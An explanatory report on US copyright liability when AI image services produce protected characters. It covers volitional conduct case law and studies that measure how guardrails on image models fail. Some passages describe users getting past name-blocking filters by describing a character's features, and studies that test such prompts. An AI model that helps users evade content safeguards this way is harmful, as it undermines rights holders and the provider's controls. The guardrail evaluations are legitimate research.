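# Who is liable when an AI-generated image infringes: image services, sellers and printers

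## Who is involved and what the law protects

Generative image services turn a typed description into a picture. Their makers train the models on very large collections of images, many of them under copyright, and some of the resulting pictures look very much like a film character or a company's logo. When someone prints one of these pictures on a shirt or mug and sells it, the owner of the character or logo might sue any of the company that runs the image service, the person who typed the description, the shop and the printer. Most of the rules discussed here come from US copyright law. Trademark law, which protects the names and signs that identify where goods come from, often applies to the same product.

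### One shirt

A seller with a small online shop types "a cheerful yellow cartoon creature in overalls" into an image service. Although she didn't name a character, she gets a picture very close to a Minion, one of the small yellow henchmen in Universal's *Despicable Me* films. She uploads the file to a print company, which prints other people's designs onto goods as orders come in. An employee there opens the file, checks it for blur and approves it. A buyer orders a shirt with the picture on it, the print company prints and mails it, and the seller keeps the difference between the price and the printing fee.

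The provider is the company that runs the model and offers it to users, and the output is the picture the model returns. The seller, the print company and the buyer are also involved. The example is invented but based on a real complaint. According to MLex's *Disney, Universal, Warners say Chinese AI company must face US copyright claims* (2026), the three studios told a US judge that Hailuo AI, an image and video service run by the Chinese company MiniMax, generates their characters, including the Minions.

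Under the US Copyright Act, liability starts from a list of acts that only the copyright owner may do or permit. Arguments about the provider and the print company tend to label each one either a neutral tool, like a photocopier in a library, or a publisher. The first label puts responsibility on whoever used the tool, and the second puts it on the company that put the work before the public. The Act doesn't use either label as a test for liability.

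### Which act touches which right

That list is section 106 of the Act, reprinted in the University of Iowa's *17 U.S.C. §106. Exclusive rights in copyrighted works*. Four of its rights come up repeatedly in making and selling a shirt: reproducing the work in copies, preparing derivative works (adaptations) from it, distributing copies to the public, and displaying the work publicly. The owner also has the sole right to authorise others to do these things.

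| Act | Who carries it out | Right it touches |
|---|---|---|
| The service generates the picture and saves it | The provider's system, on the seller's prompt | Reproduction, and adaptation if the character appears in a new pose or setting |
| The seller downloads the file and uploads it to the print company | Seller | Reproduction |
| A shop page shows the design on a shirt | Seller, often on a site that another company hosts | Public display |
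| An employee opens the file and checks it for blur | Print company | None of its own |
| A machine prints the shirt | Print company, on the buyer's order | Reproduction |
| The shirt is sold and posted | Seller and print company | Distribution |
| The buyer pays for it | Buyer | None |

GovInfo's *Title 17—Copyrights* defines its terms broadly enough to cover each of these steps. A copy is any material object in which someone has fixed a work "by any method now known or later developed", so a file on a server and a print on cotton both count. A display is public if it reaches members of the public, even when they see it in separate places and at different times, as with a shop page. It is less clear that a provider displays a picture publicly when only the user who asked for it can see it. A gallery open to all subscribers is more clearly a public display.

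The first row of the table is the hardest to resolve, because both the seller and the provider helped make that copy. US courts ask whose own conduct directly caused it, a requirement lawyers call volitional conduct. The later rows are simpler, because the print company runs the press and the seller chose the design and put it on sale. Several people can infringe the same copyright through different acts, and the owner, here Universal, may sue any or all of them.

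### How close is too close

Universal would have to prove that somebody copied the Minion to make the picture, and that the picture contains enough of what copyright protects in the character.

The seller may not be able to defend herself by saying that she had no Minion in mind and so copied nothing. A person can infringe by copying from a third party who had copied from the owner, according to the National Law Review's *Could End Users of Generative AI Systems Face Copyright Infringement Liability* (2026), and an output effectively derived from copyrighted training images may fit that description. No US court had directly decided whether this applies to users of generative AI when the article appeared in March 2026.

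The second element is substantial similarity. Copyright protects the particular way an author expresses an idea, but anyone may use the idea itself, such as a cheerful yellow creature in overalls. Federal courts in the Ninth Circuit, which covers California and its film studios, compare the works in two stages. They first set aside the unprotected elements and compare what remains, feature by feature, often with expert help. Then they ask whether an ordinary reasonable person would find the works similar in overall concept and feel. In a related test, courts in New York ask whether an ordinary observer who was not looking for differences would overlook them.

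For the shirt, yellow skin and overalls would count for little on their own. The Minion's capsule-shaped body, the thick goggles on a black strap, the one or two huge eyes and the few stray hairs count for much more, especially together. A yellow bear in overalls probably wouldn't infringe, but a capsule with goggles probably would, even if the model had changed the colour of the overalls.

If a character itself is protected by copyright, the owner need not find the film frame that the picture matches. In the leading case, DC Comics sued Mark Towle, whose business, Gotham Garage, sold replicas of the Batmobile, for copyright and trademark infringement (Cyberlaw Clinic, *DC Comics Wins Copyright Protection for Batmobile*, 2015). The Ninth Circuit held that the car itself was a protected character. JD Supra's *Holy Copyright, Batman* gives the court's three-part test. A character must have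 "physical as well as conceptual qualities", be delineated well enough that people recognise it whenever it appears, even if its appearance varies, and be "especially distinctive", with some unique elements of expression. The last part excludes stock figures such as a generic wizard. The Minions seem likely to pass, since they are more obviously characters than a car is and have kept the same build, dress and babbling speech through a whole series of films.

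The parties may still dispute whether the images are similar enough to infringe. *Alcon Entertainment LLC v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a case note by the law firm Loeb & Loeb, describes a suit over an image used at a Tesla promotional event. Alcon had refused Tesla permission to use imagery from the film *Blade Runner 2049*, and alleged that Tesla and Elon Musk then made a substitute with an AI image generator. Tesla and Musk replied that the images were not substantially similar and that their use was fair in any case. The judge refused to dismiss the claim, which means only that it may go forward. Alcon brought its direct infringement claims against the business that used the picture and its chief executive, who are in the same position as the seller in the shirt example.

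### Why the output is a question of its own

Much of the public argument about AI and copyright concerns training, when a company copies images in bulk to build its model. The company's usual defence is fair use, a US doctrine that excuses some unlicensed copying based on factors such as the purpose of the use and its effect on the owner's market. The picture of the yellow creature is a separate, later copy, so a court can compare it with a Minion without first ruling on training.

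In two 2025 rulings on language models, *Kadrey v. Meta* and *Bartz v. Anthropic*, judges in California sided with the developers on whether training on books was fair use. But according to Brooklyn Law School's *When AI Draws Batman*, the plaintiffs in both cases lacked evidence of outputs that reproduced their books. Neither judge had to decide how the law treats a model that returns a near copy. The article also suggests that a court could find an image company's training fair but its outputs infringing, because the outputs may compete with the licensed works that studios sell. That reasoning applies fairly strongly to a Minion shirt, since Universal licenses Minion merchandise.

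The case against MiniMax has gone forward over both training and outputs. Loeb & Loeb's *Disney Enterprises, Inc. v. Minimax* (2026) reports that the judge found infringement plausibly alleged in training and also in outputs that were "near perfect likenesses" of the studios' characters. The two claims are separate, so even if a court held that a company had trained its model unlawfully, a picture that resembled no protected work would still not be a copy of one.

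Output claims take more work to litigate. Bloomberg Government's *Disney’s Output Focus Puts Fresh Spin on AI Copyright Litigation* points out that each picture differs from the original in its own way, so the owner may have to argue similarity and fair use picture by picture. The lawyer Randall McCarthy, quoted there, objects that an output may be only a draft, and that you aren't "guilty of infringement before you're done painting". He has a point if a user generates a picture, reworks it heavily and never shows the first version to anyone. Even then the draft is a copy, so the user would probably need fair use to excuse it. The objection doesn't help the seller, who sent the output to print unchanged.

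### Three kinds of liability and one shield

Direct infringement means doing something reserved for the copyright owner without permission. Section 501(a), in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Chapter 5*, applies to "anyone who violates any of the exclusive rights" and does not require intent or knowledge. Someone who had no reason to suspect a problem is still an infringer. Innocence affects only the award, where a judge may lower the statutory minimum from $750 to $200 per work.

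Contributory infringement is liability for another person's infringement, and it depends on what the defendant intended. Since the Supreme Court decided *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* in March 2026, the copyright owner must show that a service provider either induced the infringement through active steps, such as advertising the infringing use, or sold a service tailored to infringement. A service is tailored to infringement if it has no substantial lawful use. Lower courts had previously accepted knowledge of the infringement plus a material contribution to it, so commentary written before the decision often describes a wider rule.

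Like contributory infringement, vicarious infringement makes a defendant liable only if someone else has infringed directly, but the defendant need not know about the infringement. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives the two conditions: the defendant profits directly from the infringement and has the right and ability to supervise the infringer. Courts have used the doctrine against the owner of an entertainment venue where performers infringed.

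Congress created the safe harbour, a defence for online services, in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. Its most used part, section 512(c), protects a service from paying damages for material that it stores "at the direction of a user". The service need not look for infringements, but it must remove infringing material quickly once it knows of the material or of facts that make the infringement apparent. It must also act on owners' notices, register an agent to receive them, have a policy of terminating repeat infringers, and not earn money directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control. If a service fails these conditions, it loses the protection, but the owner must still prove infringement. The provision fits a site that stores videos uploaded by users. It fits less easily when the provider's own model made the picture, and a print company that turns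 a stored file into a shirt is doing more than storing it.

### Where "publisher" comes from

In defamation law, which covers false statements that damage a reputation, US courts distinguish three roles. A newspaper is a publisher and can be liable much as the writer is, because it chose to print the statement. A bookshop or newsstand is a distributor, liable only if it knew or had reason to know that what it sold was defamatory. A telephone company is a conduit and is hardly ever liable for what its callers say.

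In the 1990s, judges had to apply this scheme to online services. In 1991, a federal court in New York treated CompuServe as a distributor because it did not edit the material it carried and had no reason to know of the statements at issue. In 1995, a New York state court treated Prodigy as a publisher because it screened its message boards with software and human moderators. The worry that a company that prints shirts becomes a "publisher" once an employee looks at the designs rests on the same reasoning as the Prodigy decision.

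Copyright law does not grade defendants by their role in distribution, as libel law does. A bookshop that unknowingly sells a libellous book is not liable until it has reason to know of the libel, but if it unknowingly sells a novel copied from another, it has already infringed by distributing copies to the public. The Copyright Act defines "publication" as distributing copies to the public by sale or similar means, but the definition does not separate defendants by role. Knowledge still matters for contributory infringement, the conditions of the safe harbour and the size of damages.

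Congress reacted to the Prodigy decision with section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 (GovInfo, *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*). Under it, no online service may be "treated as the publisher or speaker" of information that another content provider supplied. A content provider is anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating the information, so a company whose model produced the words or picture might struggle to use this protection even in a defamation case. Section 230 does not affect Universal's federal copyright and trademark claims over the shirt, because under subsection (e)(2) it does not "limit or expand any law pertaining to intellectual property". Those claims therefore do not depend on whether the provider and the print company are publishers under section 230.

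Federal courts disagree about whether section 230's exclusion for intellectual property claims covers state-law rights, according to *When Platforms Infringe* (2024), a note in the *American University Law Review Forum*. If the shirt showed an actor's face instead of a Minion, the actor's claim would probably rest on a state right of publicity, and section 230 might block it in some parts of the country but not in others.

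## Who makes the copy when a user types a prompt

When the seller's prompt reached the image service, a copy of a Minion was made on the provider's server. The seller was nowhere near that server, and nobody at the provider saw her prompt. Either could infringe without knowing about the Minion, so a lot depends on which of them made the copy. US judges have faced versions of this problem since the mid-1990s, when copyright owners began to sue companies whose computers copied whatever customers sent through them. Judges developed the volitional conduct requirement in response, and the dispute over image services is largely about how far those older rulings apply.

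### From a bulletin board to a button

The requirement comes from a lawsuit over Scientology texts. Dennis Erlich, a former minister of the church who had become a critic, posted parts of L. Ron Hubbard's writings to a newsgroup on Usenet, an early network of discussion forums. He got online through a bulletin board that Thomas Klemesrud ran from his home for about 500 paying users, which connected to the internet through Netcom, one of the largest access providers in the country. Netcom's software automatically copied each message and kept it for eleven days. The two organisations that held Hubbard's copyrights sued Erlich, Klemesrud and Netcom.

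In *MAI v. Peak*, the Ninth Circuit had ruled that a repair company infringed by switching on a customer's computer, because this loaded a copy of the operating system into memory. In *Religious Tech. Center v. Netcom On-Line Comm*, Judge Whyte (1995) accepted that Netcom's stored messages were also copies under that reasoning, but he declined to find that Netcom had made them. Otherwise, he reasoned, every Usenet server in the world that passed Erlich's posts along would be an infringer. He compared Netcom to the owner of a copying machine who lets the public use it, and wrote that direct infringement still needs "some element of volition or causation", which is missing when a third party merely uses the defendant's system to make a copy.

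The copyright owners had warned Netcom about Erlich, and Netcom had done nothing. Whyte thought the warning might matter for contributory infringement but had no bearing on who had made the copy. He also noted that Netcom, unlike some larger services, did not create or control the content its subscribers saw. It is much harder to say that a company does not create or control the images its model generates.

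Thirteen years later the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court for New York, extended the idea well beyond internet access in *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008). The cable company Cablevision offered its customers a video recorder with no box in the home. When a customer chose a programme with the remote control, Cablevision's central hard disks saved a copy for that customer. The judges considered whether Cablevision made the copy by designing and maintaining the system, or the customer made it by ordering the system to record a particular programme. They decided that the customer did, reasoning that the copier with a home video recorder is "the person who actually presses the button", not the machine's maker or owner. They thought the remote version too similar to treat differently.

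The court left room for some operators of automated systems to be directly liable. It contrasted the recorder with Cablevision's own video on demand, where the company picks the individual programmes in advance. It also did not decide whether a company's contribution to a copy might be "so great" that the company should be directly liable even though someone else made the copy. The judges were more willing to find Cablevision not directly liable because copyright owners could still sue it for contributory infringement, though these owners had chosen not to plead it.

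### A service built around the copying

The Supreme Court has come close to this question only once. Aereo assigned each subscriber an antenna and streamed broadcast television nearly live over the internet. It argued that its subscribers performed the programmes, because the equipment did nothing until a subscriber picked one. The Court held by six votes to three in June 2014 that Aereo itself publicly performed the programmes, according to SCOTUSblog's *American Broadcasting Companies, Inc. v. Aereo, Inc*.

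Justice Breyer's majority opinion, which JPTOS's *Am. Broad. Co. v. Aereo, Inc* excerpts, gives little weight to the subscriber's click. Aereo's service looked like cable television to viewers and broadcasters alike, and Breyer did not see how "this single difference" could turn it into a copy shop that gives its patrons a library card, as Justice Scalia had described it. In his dissent, which Techdirt's *Supreme Court Uses The Bizarre 'Looks Like A Cable Duck' Test* quotes, Scalia wrote that Aereo's subscribers "call all the shots". Aereo ran its system deliberately, and no programme would have played without it, but he thought this was too little involvement for direct liability, just as a copy shop's is. Mother Jones' *Supreme Court* (2014), published in the week of the decision, objected that a shop which copied whole books from its own library would be liable even if its customers had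 to press the button.

*Aereo* helps a studio argue that a company can't build an entire service around a protected act and then say the customer did it by clicking. But it is a fairly weak precedent against an image service. The Court was interpreting the right of public performance and relied heavily on Aereo's likeness to cable television. Virtually everything Aereo carried was also under copyright, whereas most pictures that people request from an image service presumably copy no particular work. The majority never mentioned volition, and lower courts took its silence as permission to keep requiring it. Three appeals courts cited Scalia's dissent as evidence that the requirement was well established, according to the law professor Guy Rub in *The Cox Shock*.

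The Ninth Circuit, one of those courts, has the most usable version of the requirement. To show that an automated service infringed directly, a copyright owner there must prove that the company did one of three things: exercised control beyond the general operation of its website; selected material for upload, download, transmission or storage; or instigated the copying, storage or distribution. The court applied this test in *VHT v. Zillow* (2019), in which VHT, a studio that photographs houses for estate agents, sued the property website Zillow over two groups of photographs.

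Zillow had kept 54,257 of VHT's photographs on its listing pages after the houses were sold, which VHT said its licences did not allow. Agents and other suppliers had chosen and uploaded every photograph and certified the rights in it, and Zillow's software kept or removed each one based on that certification. VHT could not prove any of the three routes to direct infringement for this group. On Digs, a home-improvement part of the site, Zillow's moderators had selected photographs and tagged them for users to search. A jury found direct infringement, and its verdict survived for 3,921 displayed photographs because moderators had chosen and tagged them. It did not survive for another 2,093 that users had saved and no moderator had tagged, although Zillow's system had put such photographs forward for possible review.

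An image provider would argue that it should be treated like Zillow with its listing pages, because no employee chooses anything when a user types a prompt. A studio would answer that Zillow's suppliers gave it finished photographs, whereas the provider's own model composes the picture, and that this is much more control than running a website. *Zillow* doesn't resolve this dispute, because Zillow made no pictures.

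### Volition or proximate cause

Judges have also disagreed about whether Whyte's phrase "volition or causation" describes one requirement or two. The Ninth Circuit has said that it describes one, because volition here means only the proximate cause that a plaintiff must prove in any tort case, and has little to do with willing or choosing. A tort is a civil wrong such as negligence or trespass, and a proximate cause is one important enough, and closely enough connected to the harm, for the law to hold a person responsible for it. In the Second Circuit's 2019 decision in *BWP Media v. Polyvore*, Judge Jon Newman agreed with the Ninth Circuit and wanted courts to call the concept causation. Judge John Walker, who had written the *Cartoon Network* opinion, insisted that volition is a separate requirement. The losing side in *Zillow* then asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the requirement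 exists at all and, if so, whether it is the same as proximate cause. The Court declined on 7 October 2019, as SCOTUSblog's *VHT Inc. v. Zillow Group Inc* records.

The choice of word can change who is liable. Robert Clarida's (2024) lecture to copyright lawyers, *Looking for "The Person Who Actually Presses the Button"*, starts with *ABKCO v. Sagan*. William Sagan bought a large collection of bootleg concert recordings, chose which to offer for download and told his chief technology officer to digitise them. In 2022 the Second Circuit held that Sagan was not directly liable, because there was no evidence that he pressed the button himself. Clarida calls this reading absurdly narrow, and it does seem to turn a remark about video recorders into a rule that would protect anyone who orders a copy but has someone else make it.

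Clarida would use ordinary tort law instead of volition, and quotes the instructions that New York judges give to juries. A person causes a harm if their conduct was a "substantial factor" in it, and several people can each be a substantial factor in the same harm. A later person's act can break the chain of causation only if it was independent, and it matters whether the earlier party should have foreseen it. Clarida thinks this explains the older cases better than volition does. In his view, Cablevision and its customer both acted deliberately, but the customer's independent choice of what to record superseded Cablevision's earlier act of building the system.

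That account has to rest mainly on the independence of the customer's choice. Foreseeability alone would have kept Cablevision in the chain of causation, since anyone who builds a television recorder can foresee that people will record television with it. Relying on independent choice makes the AI case harder for providers, because a user who has no particular work in mind has not independently chosen to copy one. Clarida himself worries that the button test could produce infringement with no direct infringer, once defendants argue that the AI pressed the button. He prefers an analogy to dynamite and wild animals, where the law holds the keeper strictly liable for the damage and the animal's intent is irrelevant.

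Who makes the copy matters more since *Cox* narrowed contributory infringement, which copyright owners had been able to fall back on if a direct claim failed. Copyhype's *Pressing the reset button on volitional conduct* (2026) points out that even Scalia defended the volitional-conduct requirement as a way to direct claims to the correct theory of liability, not to excuse defendants. The article argues that courts should rethink direct infringement now that contributory infringement is much narrower. It proposes that they stop looking for a single last actor and instead use proximate cause, which would reach companies that design and run automated systems but still excuse an access provider like Netcom.

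This argument is good as far as it goes, but it shows only that a court should ask whether an image provider is the proximate cause of an infringing picture, not that the provider always is. Rub expects courts to move somewhat in this direction. He calls the volition requirement "somewhat fragile", since the text of the Act gives it little support and lower courts apply it unevenly, and he thinks courts could easily stretch it. He mentions a recent decision in which a district judge found that Twitter had acted with volition by ignoring notices of infringement. Rub finds that result strange, and it is hard to reconcile with *Netcom*, where the warning made no difference to who had made the copy.

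### The tool argument, step by step

Providers and their defenders usually say that a model is a tool. Issues in Science and Technology's *AI and Copyright Law*, a reply to a proposal discussed below, describes generative systems as "extensions of human agency" that follow their users' prompts and decisions, and argues that users should therefore answer for the output.

1. The user starts the process by typing a prompt and asking for a picture.
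2. The system responds automatically, with no human at the provider involved.
3. The provider selects nothing in the particular case.
4. So the user, and not the provider, makes the copy.

Nobody disputes that the user starts the process, but in the older cases the user also chose the work to be copied. Erlich typed in Hubbard's text, and Cablevision's customer chose an episode of a programme. Someone at a photocopier puts the original on the glass. The seller supplied seven words, "a cheerful yellow cartoon creature in overalls", and copyright protects nothing in them. The infringing parts of the picture, the capsule-shaped body and the goggles on their black strap, came from the model. Crawford and Schultz (2024), in *The Work of Copyright Law in the Age of Generative AI*, describe most prompts as ideas that the system turns into expression, and write that the person prompting "has far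 less control over the output than the model does".

A provider can reply that Cablevision's customers did not supply the programme either. Cablevision carried it and the customer chose it, and the court still held that the customer made the copy. A prompt could be seen as a similar choice from everything the model can draw. I think this reply works well if the prompt contains the word "Minion" and badly if it doesn't. A customer who presses record knows which programme will be copied, but the seller's seven general words fit millions of different pictures, and she learned which one she had "chosen" only when it appeared on her screen.

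The system responds automatically, and the Second Circuit thought this important. It distinguished asking a human employee, who then decides to operate the copier, from commanding a machine that obeys automatically. Mala Chatterjee and Jeanne Fromer, in *Minds, Machines, and the Law* (2019), doubt that the distinction matters so much. They separate the conscious side of a mental state from its functional side, meaning what the state does, and argue that copyright law may need only the functional side. If a machine can pause and analyse a work before "choosing" to copy it, a court could treat it as the provider's agent and hold the provider directly liable.

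Some image services now filter prompts or outputs, which comes close to this description. Chatterjee and Fromer's theory could perversely make a provider that installed a filter look more like a volitional copier than one without a filter. *Zillow* points the other way, because the Ninth Circuit counted Zillow's protective software rules in the company's favour. To avoid that result for providers with filters, a court following Chatterjee and Fromer would have to ask whether the provider's system could have checked the picture, whether or not the provider had switched the checking on.

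The provider selects nothing in the particular case, in the sense that no employee picks the Minion, but the provider or the company that built its model did pick the training data. Sean Pager argues in *Who Is Liable for Infringing Generative AI Output?* that assembling a library of protected works and making it available for users to copy is itself the volitional act. He would therefore hold the provider directly liable whenever the work was in the training data and the output is substantially similar to it.

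A model is difficult to treat as a library because users can't browse the training images or order one of them, and a user may get a close copy only after trying hard for it. Pager's test would, on its face, still make the provider liable in that case. *Cartoon Network* suggests a finer distinction. Cablevision chose its channels but didn't control the programmes on them, and the court held that this was too remote to make it the one who copied them. With video on demand, by contrast, it chose each title. A developer that gathers billions of images from the open web resembles the company choosing channels, while one that deliberately trains on stills from animated films is much closer to choosing titles. On this reasoning, a studio suing over the Minions would want to know how the developer built the data set as well as whether it included them.

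If the provider's staff select the seller's creature for a gallery on the home page, they have done what Zillow's moderators did, and the tool argument no longer covers the public display. The argument has a smaller gap if the service rewrites short prompts before passing them to the model. If its software adds "with big goggles" to the seller's words, she did not give the whole command, although everything still happened automatically.

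Even if the user made the copy, the provider may have made it too. Copyhype calls the assumption that a copy can have only one maker a basic flaw in the volition cases, and that assumption is false under the jury instructions that Clarida quotes. A provider therefore needs a further reason why the user's part in making the copy should displace its own. The best one available is that the user chose the work, but that fact also varies the most from prompt to prompt.

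### Photocopier, copy shop, artist, vending machine

Lawyers on both sides compare image services with older ways of getting a copy. Providers favour the comparison with a library photocopier. It fits a user who uploads a film still and asks the service to redraw it, because the user has brought the original and wants it copied, and the machine would have copied anything else in the same way. It fits the seller poorly, because the seller brought no original.

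At a copy shop with staff, the customer brings the original but an employee runs the machine. In *Princeton University Press v. Michigan Document Services*, professors gave a shop their course readings, and its employees copied and bound them for sale to students. The Second Circuit noted that nobody in that case seriously disputed the shop's direct liability. Image providers can fairly be compared to such shops because a business that makes copies to order can't blame the customer for ordering them. But the shop's employees operated the copier, while an image provider's employees do nothing when a prompt arrives.

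The model's role is most like that of a commissioned artist. If the seller had given her seven words to an illustrator who then drew a Minion, the illustrator would have infringed, even if he had absorbed the character years earlier and believed he was inventing something. Courts have held musicians, including George Harrison, liable for this kind of subconscious copying. Like the illustrator, the model turns the idea into a drawing of a protected character, but it makes no decision to draw. A court that takes volition to mean a human act would reject the comparison for that reason, while one that takes it to mean causation might accept it.

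A vending machine shows the problem with the button test, which attributes the act to whoever presses the button. Suppose a company stocks a machine with pirated films on disc, and a customer pays and presses a button. It would be odd to say that the customer distributed the disc, because the company filled the machine and collected the money, while the customer only chose from the stock. An image service is similar to the extent that the protected character was in the model before the user typed a prompt. But the owner of a vending machine can check what is in it, whereas a provider has no list of what its model can reproduce, and most of the images it generates were never in the model in that form.

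Of the four analogies, the artist seems to fit the seller's prompt best and the photocopier worst. Many people who disagree about the right analogy probably have different prompts in mind.

### A machine as infringer, or a question for the jury

In *Who Is Responsible for AI Copyright Infringement?*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, Michael Goodyear gives the example of Shane, a student who asks the chatbot Claude for a love song, sets the words to music and posts a recording. Shane doesn't realise that the lyrics resemble Taylor Swift's "Love Story". He isn't trying to copy the song, and the company behind the chatbot doesn't want it copied. Goodyear concludes that in most such cases neither the user nor the company acts with volition. He argues that courts should therefore treat the AI system as a fictitious legal person, as they treat a corporation, and call it the direct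 infringer.

The system has no money, so the copyright owner would have to recover from the people behind it through secondary liability. Goodyear suggests a "notice and revision" test, under which a developer that learned of a specific problem, such as Shane's lyrics, would be liable if it did not take steps to stop similar outputs.

Goodyear concludes that the machine makes the copy partly because the US Copyright Office refuses to register AI-generated works, on the ground that neither developer nor user controls the expression closely enough. This inference is doubtful, because a person can infringe without being an author, as when someone photocopies a novel. The larger problem is that Goodyear published in 2024, before *Cox*, and a developer that ignored a notice about Shane's lyrics might now owe nothing for contributory infringement. The developer could still be liable for vicarious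 infringement. But because it can supervise its own system and earns money from it, a court might hold it liable for nearly everything the system did, which is the automatic liability Goodyear set out to avoid.

In *A Deep Look at Copyright's Volitional Conduct Doctrine and Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Aleksander Goranin traces the volitional conduct requirement to the harshness of the rule in *MAI v. Peak* and reads the later cases as developing a doctrine of proximate causation. He drafts a jury instruction for applying the requirement to generative AI and examines how a developer's precautions might count. He does not think the requirement can decide a case alone, since courts must also consider fair use and secondary liability.

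A jury instruction suits the problem because the relevant facts vary so much from picture to picture. A jury could also weigh the provider's precautions. If a provider blocks the word "Minion" and a user gets round the block with a carefully worded description, the user has played a larger part in making the copy, and the provider has a better claim that an independent act broke the chain of causation. If the provider knows that ordinary prompts return Minions and does nothing, it is difficult to attribute the next Minion to the user. This approach is in some tension with Whyte's view that a warning can't change who made a copy. A court could reconcile the two by treating precautions as evidence of how the system worked rather than as a test of whether the provider behaved well.

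### Naming, describing or omitting the character

Suppose four users enter different prompts and each receives the same picture, a recognisable Minion. The table compares the button test from *ABKCO* with proximate cause. The last column is a prediction because the older cases do not deal with a system that supplies the expression.

| Prompt | Who chose the character | Maker under the button test | Likely maker under proximate cause |
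|---|---|---|---|
| "a Minion waving" | The user, by name | User | User, perhaps with the provider |
| "a yellow capsule-shaped creature with thick goggles on a black strap" | The user, feature by feature | User | User, with a somewhat stronger case against the provider |
| "a cheerful yellow cartoon creature in overalls" | Nobody clearly did | User | Provider, perhaps with the user |
| "a silly mascot for a banana stall" | Nobody; it came unasked | User | Provider |

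The button test gives the same answer in every row, which is a good reason to distrust it. It doesn't distinguish a user who asked for a Minion from one who wanted a banana mascot, because both pressed the same button.

The tool argument is strongest when the prompt names the character, because the user selected the work and set off the copying, much as Cablevision's customer did. Pager would hold this user directly liable because she intended the output to contain expression from a specific work and it did. He would also hold the provider liable, since he thinks its responsibility depends on the training data and is the same in all four rows. Under proximate cause, the provider has a reasonable defence, though a jury could still find that the provider was a substantial factor in the copying.

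Describing a character in detail is nearly as bad for the user as naming it. Someone who lists the goggles, the strap and the capsule shape almost certainly has a Minion in mind, and may have left out the name only to get past a filter. A judge or jury can infer intent from the prompt's wording.

The seller's own prompt is the difficult case. Yellow skin and overalls suggest a Minion to anyone who has seen the films, so a studio could argue that she was trying to get one. She could answer that her words fit thousands of different creatures and that the model produced the most famous one. Her generation history might decide the matter. If she generated forty pictures and kept the only one with goggles, it looks much more like she chose the character. That would be strong evidence about her liability for the shirt, but weaker evidence about who made the picture, because she chose it after the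 copy existed.

With the banana mascot, it is hard to find anything the user did that caused the picture to show a Minion in particular. If a court requires a human act aimed at the copy, there may be no direct infringer of the reproduction right, the outcome Clarida fears. If the court instead asks whose conduct was a substantial factor in the picture being a Minion, the provider is the only serious candidate.

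The volition dispute does little to help the seller, because it concerns only the copy on the provider's server. She did everything after that herself, whatever her prompt said.

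## How often image models produce protected characters, and what filters stop

Whether a court treats the user or the provider as the maker of a copy depends partly on how often a model draws a protected character for someone who never named it. Researchers have measured something close to this since 2024, but most of their prompts describe a character in detail. Those prompts are more like asking for a Minion without using the name than like the seller's seven vague words.

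### Drawing a character without its name

*Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested five image models and one video model on 50 characters from 18 studios, including Mario, Elsa and Pikachu. Its main results come from Playground v2.5, an image model that anyone can download. The model drew about 30 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names, and about 24 when prompted with 60-word descriptions that left out the names. Keywords also worked, especially words that often appear beside a character's name in LAION, a huge public collection of captioned web images. Five such words per character produced nearly as many characters as the full descriptions. The prompt "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario.

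GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images, was used to label whether each picture showed a protected character. Its labels matched the majority view of six of the researchers on 82.5% of a 200-picture sample, which seems good enough for a rough count. The descriptions are a bigger problem for measuring accidental copying, because GPT-4 wrote them to fit specific characters. It wrote a hundred for each character, and the 24 successes came from the ones ranked closest to the characters' names. The lowest-ranked descriptions produced 16.

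Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating and Mitigating IP Infringement in Visual Generative AI*, used five human judges instead. They tested only Mario and five superheroes, all from very high-grossing franchises. Prompts that named the character produced it nearly every time. When prompts described the character without naming it, Midjourney's rate ranged from 86% for Batman to 100% for Spider-Man, and the rate for DALL·E 3 inside ChatGPT ranged from 35% for Mario to 83% for Spider-Man. Each of these commercial services got only 20 descriptions per character, and some of the descriptions were very detailed. The one for Spider-Man specified a red and blue suit with a web-like design and large white eyes.

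The broadest recent measurement comes from Sony AI, whose parent company owns film and game characters. In *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models*, Hoag, Modas and colleagues (2026) ran 1,809 prompts through 14 image models in March 2026. The prompts covered 201 superheroes, cartoon characters, video game characters, celebrities and company logos. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, judged whether each image contained anything recognisable. On average, about 50% of prompts that named the subject produced something recognisable, compared with 27–28% of prompts that only described it. Descriptions produced recognisable superheroes most often (nearly half the time) and recognisable celebrities least often (about 8%).

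| Model | Prompts refused | Recognisable result, all prompts | Recognisable result, cartoon characters described in 60 words without the name |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLUX.1-dev (Black Forest Labs) | 0% | 34% | 30% |
| Stable Image Ultra (Stability AI) | 1% | 38% | 22% |
| Imagen 4 (Google) | 5% | 49% | 42% |
| Nano Banana (Google) | 11% | 45% | 40% |
| DALL·E 3 (OpenAI) | 11% | 18% | 15% |
| GPT Image 1 (OpenAI) | 16% | 40% | 38% |
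| Gen-4 Image (Runway) | 31% | 19% | 22% |
| Nova Canvas (Amazon) | 37% | 14% | 11% |
| Titan Image G2 (Amazon) | 50% | 17% | 13% |
| Mean of all 14 | 12% | 34% | 27% |

The last column is the closest to a Minion. The chance of a recognisable picture there ranged from about one in nine to two in five, depending on the service. These figures could be too high, because the judging model tends to flag protected material where human labellers don't, and nobody checked these particular outputs by hand. They could also be too low, because a small language model wrote the descriptions and got some of them wrong, giving Wonder Woman golden hair, for example. The fall from the 2024 rates doesn't show that models have improved, because the newer test includes logos, celebrities and less famous characters.

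The figures for video come from older models. In the test by He and colleagues, VideoFusion drew about 28 of the 50 characters when prompted with their names. In the test by Wang and colleagues, Stable Video Diffusion reproduced the six characters from descriptions 46% to 90% of the time.

None of these studies estimated how often a prompt like the seller's, written with no character in mind, produces one anyway. The plumber result shows only that it happens, and that a generic phrase can be enough to produce a very famous character.

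### Four kinds of precaution

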